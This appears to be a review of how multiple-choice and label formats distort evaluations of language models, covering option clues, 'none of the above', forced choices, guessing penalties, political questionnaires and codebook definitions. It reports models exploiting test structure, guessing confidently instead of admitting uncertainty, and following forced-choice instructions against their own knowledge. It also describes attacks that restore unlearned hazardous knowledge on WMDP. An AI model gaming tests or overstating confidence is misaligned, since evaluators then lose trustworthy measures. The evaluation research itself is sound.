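Delaying the options does less to keep a model from using their clues if the model can reason again once it sees them. Piercy and colleagues tested three systems that search a video in steps, and compared showing the options from the start with showing them only at the last step. On EgoSchema, the Gaia system scored 81.0% with the options from the start and 80.8% with them at the end. When it answered in free text, without options, it scored 18% or 24%, depending on which of two language models judged the answers. In all 18 combinations of system and benchmark, showing the options last changed the score by at most 3.4 points. The options therefore helped mainly with the final choice, when the system could compare them with everything it had found, and much less with the search.

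### None of the above and harder distractors

Raman and colleagues also tried to make the options less useful. In a random 1/k of the questions, they replaced the correct option with "No other option is correct", and in the rest they replaced a distractor with it. The new option was therefore correct about as often as any other, and a model could no longer assume that one of the remaining options must be right.

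This lowered models' scores when they weren't shown the question. Reasoning models' lead over other models in this stem-free test fell from 12.6% to 5.3%. But they chose the new option 56% of the time, about twice as often as it was correct, and in their written reasoning they often treated the test as a trick question. Part of the drop may therefore come from a new bias rather than the loss of clues.

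When reasoning models also saw the question, most scored 2 to 15 points lower with the new option, "No other option is correct," than with the ordinary ones. DeepSeek R1 70B used the new option selectively, choosing it on 58% of the questions where it was correct and on only 6% of the others. Raman and colleagues say that most reasoning models followed this pattern, but their figures for the three Phi-4 models and QwQ-32B don't fit it well, since these models chose the new option on only 12% to 36% of the questions where it was correct. Other studies of "none of the above" examine whether a model can reject every option, which is a somewhat different ability.

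Adding harder distractors didn't reliably fix the problem. After a correction for guessing, most models gained less from the options alone on MMLU-Pro, which has more options per question, than on MMLU. But two Mistral models gained more on MMLU-Pro, and reasoning models gained more on MMLU-Pro than other models did on MMLU.

*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, the version published at the ICML conference in 2026, adds that the wrong option a model chooses often misrepresents its actual error. If the model's own wrong answer isn't on the list, it has to choose a different one. Testers may therefore misjudge which misconceptions a model has if they rely on counts of the wrong options it chose.

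### When using the options is a skill

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger question whether answering correctly without the stem is always a flaw. They tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA, with and without the stem. Without it, all the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

They also compared each model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models were given the question, but in only 15 when they weren't. Raman and colleagues had found that reasoning models did better than all the others when given only the options, but they were comparing different models, so some of that advantage may come from the reasoning models' knowledge rather than from reasoning.

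To see how the models succeeded without the question, the researchers read 180 samples of their reasoning on ARC questions and sorted the strategies. Some were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, and these were associated with wrong answers. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, described what the options had in common or tried to guess the question. When a model guessed the question and chose the correct answer, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose incorrectly.

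This evidence depends on the assumption that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. To support this assumption, the researchers report that GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time, and that the reasoning mentioned clues they had planted. These checks show that the reasoning is informative, but a model could still choose an option for one reason and write down another.

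Even if most of the strategies are legitimate, the problem that Raman and colleagues describe remains. Reconstructing a missing question takes skill, and a test of general reasoning might reasonably reward it. But people who ask a chatbot a question usually don't supply four possible answers, so the difference between its multiple-choice and free-text scores matters for predicting how well it will do.

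Developers can also train a model by rewarding it for choosing the correct option. Guo, Ge and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* that this may reward random guessing and simple elimination instead of reasoning.

### Scoring what the question adds

Another approach keeps the options but changes the readout. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, measure how much the question changes the probability of each option. They call their score the normalized probability shift by the question, or NPSQ:

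NPSQ = [log P(option | question, options) − log P(option | options)] / [−log P(option | options)]

The numerator is the rise in log probability from adding the question. The denominator is the largest possible rise, because a probability can't exceed 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. An option scores 0 if the question doesn't change its probability and 1 if the question makes it certain. In answer-text scoring, where the prompt doesn't list the options, the calculation compares the prompt with and without the question.

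In the example about Jupiter's bulge, the question raised the probability of "Tides" from 0.005 to 0.05 and that of the correct answer, "It spins very fast", from 0.0001 to 0.012. NPSQ is 0.43 for "Tides" and 0.52 for "It spins very fast". The correction by Holtzman and colleagues also compares the two probabilities, but unlike NPSQ, it doesn't divide by the largest possible rise.

Cho and colleagues measured how often the options mattered more than the question. They took the score gap between the two highest-scoring options without the question, and compared it with how much adding the question changed that gap. The original gap was larger than the change in roughly 20% to 40% of answers when the prompt listed the options, and in 50% to 60% with answer-text scoring.

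They then replaced one distractor with an irrelevant text. With ordinary answer-text scoring on HellaSwag, Llama 3.1 8B chose "Hello, everyone." on 93% of questions, and its accuracy fell by 54 points. With NPSQ, it chose such irrelevant texts on fewer than 0.2% of questions. NPSQ helped less with letter scoring. On MMLU, replacing a distractor with an instruction to ignore the other options changed 27% of answers under the usual readout and 10% under NPSQ.

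These results show that NPSQ resists one kind of distraction, but it can also fail to credit what a model knows. If three options are false statements and one is true, a model that knows the subject can prefer the true one without seeing the question. On MMLU with letter scoring, when the options influenced Llama 3.1 8B's choice more than the question did, the choice was still right about 60% of the time. Some of these correct answers may come from clues in the options and others from knowledge of the facts, and NPSQ removes credit for both.

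NPSQ can even select the wrong option when the model is nearly certain of the correct one. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.99 without the question and 0.98 with it. The wrong option's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02. The correct option then gets an NPSQ of −1.01 and the wrong one gets 0.15. NPSQ is therefore more useful for checking how much the options influence a model than as a replacement for accuracy.

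### Clues in a test of hazardous knowledge

Clues in the options can affect claims about safety. Researchers use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions, as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build weapons. If a model scores low after a developer has tried to remove such knowledge, researchers treat the score as evidence that the removal worked.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined the 1,273 four-option questions in the biology part. Always choosing the longest option answered 46% correctly. Three language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, which left a version with 868 questions that is harder to answer from clues.

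They used both versions to test 6.9-billion-parameter models that they had trained from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on text from which a filter had removed most documents on the hazardous topics. The two filtered models in the table differ in how much text the filter removed.

| Training text | All questions | The 405 removed questions | The 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
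| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The strongly filtered model scored 15 points above chance on the full test, but less than 10 points above chance on the remaining questions. The full-test score alone could suggest that the model had retained a fair amount of the knowledge.

Removing the 405 questions eliminates clues, but it also discards some questions that reflect knowledge of biology. The strong filter lowered the score on the removed questions by 24 points, compared with 8.5 points on the others. If models could answer them from length or style alone, removing biology from the training text should have made little difference. Knowing some biology probably helped models recognize the true statement even without the question.

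O'Brien and colleagues also made an answer-text version with 1,076 questions, leaving out those that make sense only when the model can see every option. The filtered models scored near chance on it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which the researchers hadn't trained, scored 72.4% on the full test, 64.6% on the 868 questions and 46.3% on the answer-text version. The drop to 46.3% can't come from clues alone, because answer-text scoring also penalizes correct answers for their length or wording.

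The format can also change conclusions about whether removed knowledge has returned. To attack a safeguard, researchers alter a model and check whether it can answer the questions again. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by disturbing their internal activity, multiple-choice scores rose but answer-text scores didn't. They suspect the attack taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

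*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports a similar split for unlearning, further training intended to remove knowledge from a finished model. After an attack that trained the model again, letter scores recovered to the original model's level, but answer-text scores didn't recover as much. A tester would conclude from the letter scores that the knowledge had only been hidden, but might conclude from the answer-text scores that it was gone.

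Option length may contribute to the accuracy that models regain when an attack reverses unlearning. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 questions from the cybersecurity part of WMDP after such an attack. The correct option was the longest on 52% of the 21 questions where the attack raised accuracy, and on 14% of the other seven. With so few questions, this is only a hint that the attacked models had learned to prefer long, detailed options. Testers could check by rewriting the wrong options to match the length of the correct one and repeating the attack.

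## Having to pick exactly one answer

A forced-choice test requires the model to pick exactly one label and doesn't let it abstain, qualify its answer or ask a question. Even when the options contain no clues, such a test can record the same answer from models with very different knowledge.

Suppose two models answer a four-option question whose correct answer is A. One gives the options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24. Letter scoring records A for both, so both get full marks.

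If the models' probabilities match how often they are right, differences in confidence can show up in their scores over many questions. A model with a confidence of 0.97 on every question would score about 97%, and one with a confidence of 0.28 would score about 28%. But models with different patterns of confidence can also get the same score. A model whose confidence is 0.97 on half the questions and 0.28 on the rest would average 62.5%, the same as a model whose confidence is 0.625 throughout. Only the first model's confidence could help a user decide which half of its answers to trust, but the test records only the answer each model picks.

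Uncertainty isn't the only thing that a single letter hides:

| What the model might say if it could | Probabilities it might give A, B, C and D |
|---|---|
| "I have no idea" | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| "None of these is right" | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| "It's A or B, but I don't know which" | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 |
| "A and B are both acceptable" | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 |

As the table shows, recording the probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem. When a model is about to answer with a letter, nearly all the probability goes to the option letters, so a model that rejects every option can produce the same probabilities as one that doesn't know the answer. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to change which answers the model is allowed to give.

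### Choosing the least wrong option

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, tested whether a model that picks the right option also rejects the others. They used questions from MMLU and from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. For each of seven models, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in every order of the options. They then turned each option into a separate statement and asked the model whether it was correct. The MMLU results for five of the models, without solved examples, were:

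| Model | Right options accepted | Wrong options rejected |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.3% | 43.7% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 90.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% |

GPT-4o accepted 27% of the wrong options on questions it had always answered correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that models pick the least incorrect option without treating it as the only correct one.

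A habit of saying yes could produce much of the same pattern, because it would make a model accept too many false statements without affecting its choice among four options. The yes-or-no question is also a forced choice, and the recorded answer may not be what the model would have written. On the true statements that LLaMA 3 8B accepted, "yes" had an average probability of only 16% and "no" was even less likely, so most of the probability was on other words. The experiment shows that a correct letter doesn't guarantee correct judgments about the other options, but it may exaggerate how often models believe those options.

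The researchers also looked for partial knowledge behind wrong answers. When asked to select every option that seemed correct, the models included the right option in 79% to 94% of cases. This may not reflect partial knowledge, because they also included their original wrong choice in 67% to 92% of cases and may simply have selected most of the list.

A better test replaced the wrong option the model had chosen with a meaningless string. A random guess among the three remaining options would be right 33% of the time. On MMLU the models were right 40% to 58% of the time, so they knew something about many of the questions they had originally got wrong. On MedMCQA, LLaMA 3 8B got 31% and Mixtral 35%, about the same as guessing.

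### When "none of the above" is correct

Another way to test whether a model can reject options is to replace the correct option with "None of the above". On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in every order of the options, it chose "None of the above" 60% of the time. The four open models that Wang and colleagues tested chose it 17% to 25% of the time.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made the same replacement on 13,346 MMLU questions, with the wording "None of the other answers". Accuracy on the English questions changed as follows:

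| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

The two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, lost the smallest shares of their original scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, far below the 25% that guessing would give. Ignorance can't explain a score that low, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest it did so because exam questions often include such an option but seldom make it the correct one.

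They interpret the drops mainly as a sign that models had memorized answers. As evidence, they report that models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on MMLU, which is public, and 50% on a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. But the gap could come from differences in the exams' content. Memorization should also cause larger losses in the questions' original language, but average losses were slightly larger in translation. On MMLU, models lost 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the entrance questions, they lost 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

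There is also a flaw in the design, since "None of the other answers" was correct on every altered question. A model that always chose it would have scored 100% without knowing anything. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, avoided this by also testing the option as a distractor. They averaged the accuracy of 28 models on three versions of suitable MMLU questions:

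| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original question | 73.8% |
| "None of the above" replaces the right option | 35.0% |
| "None of the above" replaces a wrong option | 67.4% |

The models did worst by far when the new option was the correct answer, which means they chose it too rarely. Scores fell by 18% in college mathematics and by 66% in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest this is probably because a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and find that it isn't listed, whereas in ethics it has to compare the options with one another.

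Some questions no longer work when the correct answer is replaced. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", and "an embryo" is among the distractors. With "a fetus" removed, a sensible person might choose "an embryo" as close enough. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen out questions like this, along with those whose options form a sequence.

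### Two wrong options and no way out

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, removed the right answer from the options without offering any substitute. In one prompt, they asked for 0 + 0, gave the options 1 and 4, and included the instruction "Respond solely with A or B." They counted how often a model pointed out the problem or gave the correct sum anyway. In one condition, they warned the model that the answer might not be among the options. In another, they told it to choose an option even if both were wrong.

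| Model | Accuracy with the right option present | Objected or gave the sum: warned | No hint | Told to choose anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.5% | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could clearly do the arithmetic. A one-sentence warning moved it from almost never objecting to almost always objecting, so when it chose A or B without the warning, it was following the instruction and not reporting what it believed the sum to be. Llama 3.1 405B's results are harder to explain, since the model objected more often when told to choose anyway than when given no hint.

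Góral and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful makes them more compliant. Without a hint, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B objected or gave the sum 99% of the time, compared with 16% for the version trained on human preferences. But the preference-trained version of DeepSeekMath-7B did so 100% of the time, more than its base version, so such training doesn't always have this effect.

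The same problem arises in safety questions. In one question about how to use household bleach, the two options are leaving the container open indoors and mixing the bleach with ammonia. GPT-4o mini chose the open container, which is bad advice but less dangerous than the mixture. A forced label would record that choice as a recommendation. Across 50 such questions, GPT-4o rejected the options 88% of the time without a hint and 68% of the time when told to choose anyway.

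### Does the extra option test something else?

An ordinary multiple-choice question requires a model only to rank the options. Adding "none of the above" also requires a cutoff for how good an option must be to count as correct. Two models could rank every option identically and get the same ordinary score, yet score very differently on the altered questions because one has a stricter cutoff. On this view, the large drops in score measure a tendency to avoid an unusual option and reveal little about knowledge.

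A training experiment by Tam and colleagues gives this objection some support. They trained Llama 3 8B on questions in which "None of the above" was sometimes correct, and compared it with a version trained only on ordinary questions. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the option was correct and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed, from 63.2% to 63.6%. The model had mostly become more willing to choose the option, but that doesn't explain the whole change, because average accuracy across the two kinds of "None of the above" questions rose by about ten points.

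The wording of the option matters too. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters chose the correct option 32.3% of the time when it read "None of the above", but only 13.4% of the time when it read "Answer not found". People also have trouble when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues cite an exam study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% on such questions.

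There is still a case for including an option that rejects all the other answers. A user may ask a question that rests on a false assumption or offer a list of causes that omits the real one, and a model that can't reject what it is given will mislead that user. Questions altered to make this option correct also separated strong models from weak ones better. In science and mathematics subjects, the gap in accuracy between the top and bottom 27% of models on a typical question rose from 0.37 to 0.47.

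The option tests a different ability, which is worth measuring separately. It's a mistake to treat the drop in score as the share of the original score that was fake. Testers should make the option correct about as often as any other, as Raman and colleagues did, so that a model gains no advantage by avoiding it or always choosing it.

### Why guessing pays

"None of the above" means that every listed option is wrong, so a model needs a separate "I don't know" option to express uncertainty. The usual marking scheme discourages choosing that option. It gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so a model whose best answer has probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and zero by choosing "I don't know". Answering is therefore better whenever p is above zero.

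Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that giving no credit for "I don't know" helps explain why language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined are scored this way. On those benchmarks, a model that admits uncertainty will rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

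The repair is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs c points, the average score from answering is:

average score = p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). A tester who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold t can set c/(1 + c) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

c = t/(1 − t)

The table applies this rule to the two models from the start of the section, whose confidence in A was 0.97 and 0.28. "I don't know" always scores zero.

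| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score at confidence 0.97 | Average score at confidence 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.94 | −0.44 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.88 | −1.88 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.70 | −6.20 |

Kalai and colleagues state a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. On a four-option test, the correction for guessing described earlier is a penalty of 1/3. A model that can rule out even one distractor still gains by guessing under that correction, so a larger penalty is needed to discourage those guesses.

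Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first model guesses and gets 10 right, while the second outputs "I don't know". Ordinary marking gives the first model 70 points and the second 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the first model's score falls to 40 (70 − 30) and the second's stays at 60.

Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the threshold and the penalty in the prompt. Otherwise the ranking will depend on how well each model's usual level of caution happens to match a hidden penalty. They also propose adding the rule to established benchmarks, since a separate test of honesty would have little influence while most leaderboards still reward guessing. Testers can repeat the test with several thresholds to check whether a model's behavior tracks its real chance of being right.

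The resulting score mixes knowledge with self-assessment. A knowledgeable model will lose points if it is overconfident or ignores the stated threshold. A hospital or a bank may want to measure both, but the score is unsuitable as a measure of knowledge alone. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would behave as the rule intends. Testers can partly separate knowledge from self-assessment by publishing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions alongside the combined score.

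Another approach asks for a number instead of a decision to answer or abstain. The tester can grade that number with the Brier score, as in the forecasting test above. If the model states a confidence of q and its true chance of being right is p, its average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is lowest when q equals p, so a model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added such a term to the training reward and report that both accuracy and calibration improved. They also warn that rewarding only correct answers often makes a model's confidence less reliable, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess.

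### Forced answers to political questions

Opinion questions have no answer key, so a test can't penalize wrong answers to them. Many studies of political bias in language models use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

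*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten of those studies used prompts meant to force a choice. To see how forcing a choice affected the answers, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the propositions and the four options without telling them they had to pick one.

The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, chose an option on 75.8% of the propositions, while Llama 2 7B did so on 6.5%. Three of the four GPT models never chose one, and the fourth did so once. The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't fit the format. In 95 of them, the model said that it couldn't hold or express an opinion. It gave arguments for both sides in 63 and for one side in 22, and it refused outright in only 6. Most of these replies therefore had content that the four options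 couldn't record.

The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions, up to "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". Mistral 7B v0.1 chose an option every time under all the forcing prompts, and the GPT-3.5 models did so at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. The GPT-4 models hardly ever complied. A study that drops invalid replies would compare models on different sets of propositions or leave out the least compliant models.

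Even the compliant models gave unstable answers. Röttger and colleagues reworded the opening question in ten ways, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 14. Between two of the wordings, GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on the economic and social scales, farther than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. The positions changed again when the models could answer in open text.

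In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) list subjective questions as one of the things the multiple-choice format tests badly. They recommend having models write and explain their own answers instead.

### Texts that fit more than one label

Forced labels cause a related problem when researchers use a language model as a judge, to grade or label texts. Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its labels with people's. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a text has more than one reasonable label, as when a comment may be toxic in one cultural setting and harmless in another. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, calls this rating indeterminacy.

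Suppose 100 people must label a comment "toxic" or "not toxic", and 40 choose "toxic". Perhaps 40 are sure it is toxic and 60 are sure it isn't. Or perhaps all 100 think either label is reasonable, and 60 happen to pick "not toxic" when forced. The share of people who accept the label "toxic" is 40% in the first case and 100% in the second, but the recorded labels are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if people never make mistakes, researchers can't recover the missing information from forced labels unless there is a separate label for every combination of labels that a person might accept.

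Having to pick exactly one answer can make a good judge look bad. Imagine that people and a judge agree completely about 100 comments, including that 30 of them could reasonably be labeled either "toxic" or "not toxic". If people label those 30 "not toxic" and the judge labels them "toxic", the comparison will show 30 disagreements.

Guerdan and colleagues showed how much this matters with Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data contain only forced ratings, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted that label. They then measured how often each judge made the same decision as people about whether to allow or suppress a comment:

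| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The usual measure of agreement, based on the most common forced label, selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every row of the table. With an assumed share of 30%, that choice was about a third worse than Mistral Small. The better choice therefore depends on that share, which the forced ratings didn't measure. The table doesn't show that Mistral Small is a good judge, since a judge that called nearly every comment toxic would also improve as the assumed share rose.

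The tester can easily avoid this problem before collecting labels by letting raters select every label they consider reasonable, or by adding a "maybe" option defined to mean that both labels fit. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per text with a complete label set was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per text with an incomplete set.

### The case for forcing a choice

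Some researchers force a choice on purpose, because a model trained to sound neutral may still lean one way, and a format that allows hedging would not show it. Röttger and colleagues quote one earlier study that describes its prompt as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) more modestly defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for comparing models on a large scale, while conceding that it misses much of what a free answer would contain. It also cites a finding that models' political leanings point in the same direction across different questionnaires.

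Röttger and colleagues' data partly support this defense. GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, although their exact positions moved a lot. Random choices would have scattered around the center. But the researchers also cite an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist when the propositions were negated. If most propositions point the same way, a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will seem to have a leaning, so testers looking for real leanings should include each proposition and its negation.

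Forcing a choice is easiest to justify when the model will face the same choice in use. A moderation filter has to allow or block each comment, so a forced label measures the decision it will actually make. A chatbot that discusses taxes with a voter doesn't have to pick an option, so a tester should at least report how often it picked one without pressure. The GPT-3.5 version that chose an option on one of 62 propositions without pressure did so on 61 when the prompt said that the user would otherwise lose their job. Its position on the political compass therefore comes almost entirely from answers it gave only under pressure.

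## Label names and definitions in classification

A moderation filter that has to block or allow each comment needs a rule for which comments to block. Researchers who count protests in news reports or hate speech on social media also need a rule for what qualifies. These researchers usually write the rule in a codebook, a document that defines each category and explains how to treat difficult cases, and then have a language model sort thousands of texts.

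Four parts of a classification task can change while the texts stay the same: the labels' names, such as "toxic", their written definitions, whether the label set includes an option such as "other" or "unclear", and the order in which the prompt lists the labels.

### One message under two definitions

Suppose a player in an online game writes to a teammate, "You're useless, uninstall the game." The message is toxic under a codebook that defines toxic messages as any behavior that disrupts the game for others, but not under one that defines them as attacks on people for their race, religion or gender. If people labeled the test messages by the first definition and the model applies the second, the model's answer counts as an error, even though it may have applied its definition correctly.

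In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) distinguish between errors caused by an incomplete definition and errors in applying a definition. They compare four published codebooks for protests. Angry young people smashing shop windows wouldn't count as a protest under the codebook of ACLED, a large dataset on political violence, because ACLED excludes violence by participants. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which counts protests in the United States, allows violence by participants.

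Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, measured how often such differences change a model's labels. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 the same texts with competing published definitions of six concepts. The models could answer "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate". As a control, the researchers also reworded some definitions without changing their rules. The ranges below cover the three models:

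| Concept | Labels that changed with another definition | Labels that changed with rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |

One of the texts reported that about a dozen people had protested outside a high school. All three models classified it as a protest under ACLED's definition, which requires three participants, but not under another that requires 50, and their explanations cited the 50-person minimum. Qwen classified 5.5% of the 3,249 texts as protests under the strictest definition and 66.1% under the loosest.

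The figures for protest, assassination and terrorism may be unusually high, because the researchers deliberately included borderline texts. The 61% for fake news comes from Sonnet, which gave nearly every text the same label and changed that label when the definition changed. The figures for hate speech are misleadingly low. Few labels could change, because the models labeled at most 3.3% of those texts as hate speech under any definition. Gemma's share still ranged from 0.3% to 2.8% depending on the definition, a ninefold difference.

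Even revising a single codebook can change the results. The 2024 edition of the Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook no longer covers labor strikes. Switching to it from the 2021 edition lowered the share of texts counted as protests by 7.3 percentage points for Gemma, 8.5 for Qwen and 1.7 for Sonnet. A researcher who changed editions partway through a study could report a fall in protests when there was none.

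In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) ran a similar test on toxic language with nine models and five datasets, swapping in definitions from other datasets. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group, lowered the share of texts the models flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest ones raised it by 9 to 13. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout. A model's confidence may reflect how well it applied the definition it was given, so it doesn't show whether the researcher supplied the right one.

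Average accuracy was 82.0% with each dataset's own definition and between 76.4% and 82.6% with the borrowed ones. One borrowed definition did slightly better than the datasets' own, perhaps because annotators didn't follow their written definition closely, or because the borrowed definition was closer to the concept of toxicity the models had already learned.

### Does the model follow the definition or the name?

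A label's name and definition usually point to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Testers can find out by making the two conflict, for example by defining "toxic" as advertising and "spam" as insults. Given a message that insults a teammate, a model that follows the definitions will answer "spam", and one that follows the names will answer "toxic".

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, reassigned every definition to a different label in three political codebooks. Mistral 7B then labeled 1,000 texts from each dataset under ten such rearrangements:

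| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Chose a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of US protests | 11% | 56% | 32% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 65% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 58% |

The remaining replies contained no valid label. A random choice would match the new definition about 12% of the time for protests, which had eight labels, and about 8% for political violence, which had twelve, so the model hardly followed the definitions. In a smaller test with one rearrangement, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, followed the new definitions on about a quarter of the texts in the first two datasets and on none of the manifesto sentences.

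Fine-tuning two small models on human-labeled texts made them more accurate under the normal codebook. Under the rearranged codebooks, it made them apply the original labels more often in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 5 to 29 points. It reliably increased their use of the new definitions in only one of the six, by 2 points. A researcher who fine-tunes a model on old labels and then revises the codebook may therefore keep getting labels that fit the old codebook.

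Solved examples in the prompt can also outweigh the definitions. When Mishra and colleagues reassigned every definition but left the original labels on the examples, Mistral's F1 score against the new definitions was at most 0.025. (F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Relabeling the examples to match the new definitions raised the score to between 0.49 and 0.70. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) found that when Mistral had fewer than 16 examples for detecting illicit advertising, it relied heavily on the ordinary meaning of the label names, even when the researchers had switched "benign" and "illicit".

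Meaningless names are a gentler test, because they remove the hint without adding a false one. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small open models identify which of 15 political actions one party had directed at another. With short definitions, the models were right 61% of the time under the normal names. Their F1 score was 0.57 when names such as "LABEL_1" replaced the normal ones, and 0.11 when the researchers swapped the real names. The prompts still contained some of the original names, in the instructions and in parts of the definitions. These could have helped the models when the labels were meaningless and misled them when the labels were swapped, so neither score shows the effect of the names alone.

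Still, the contrast suggests that models can use definitions despite their low scores with swapped names. They seem able to use a definition when the name gives no hint, but favor the name when the two conflict. Swapping is also an unnatural test, since no researcher would call a hunger strike a "march". Mamaev and colleagues instead compared reasonable definitions of the same name, and their newer and larger models clearly responded to them.

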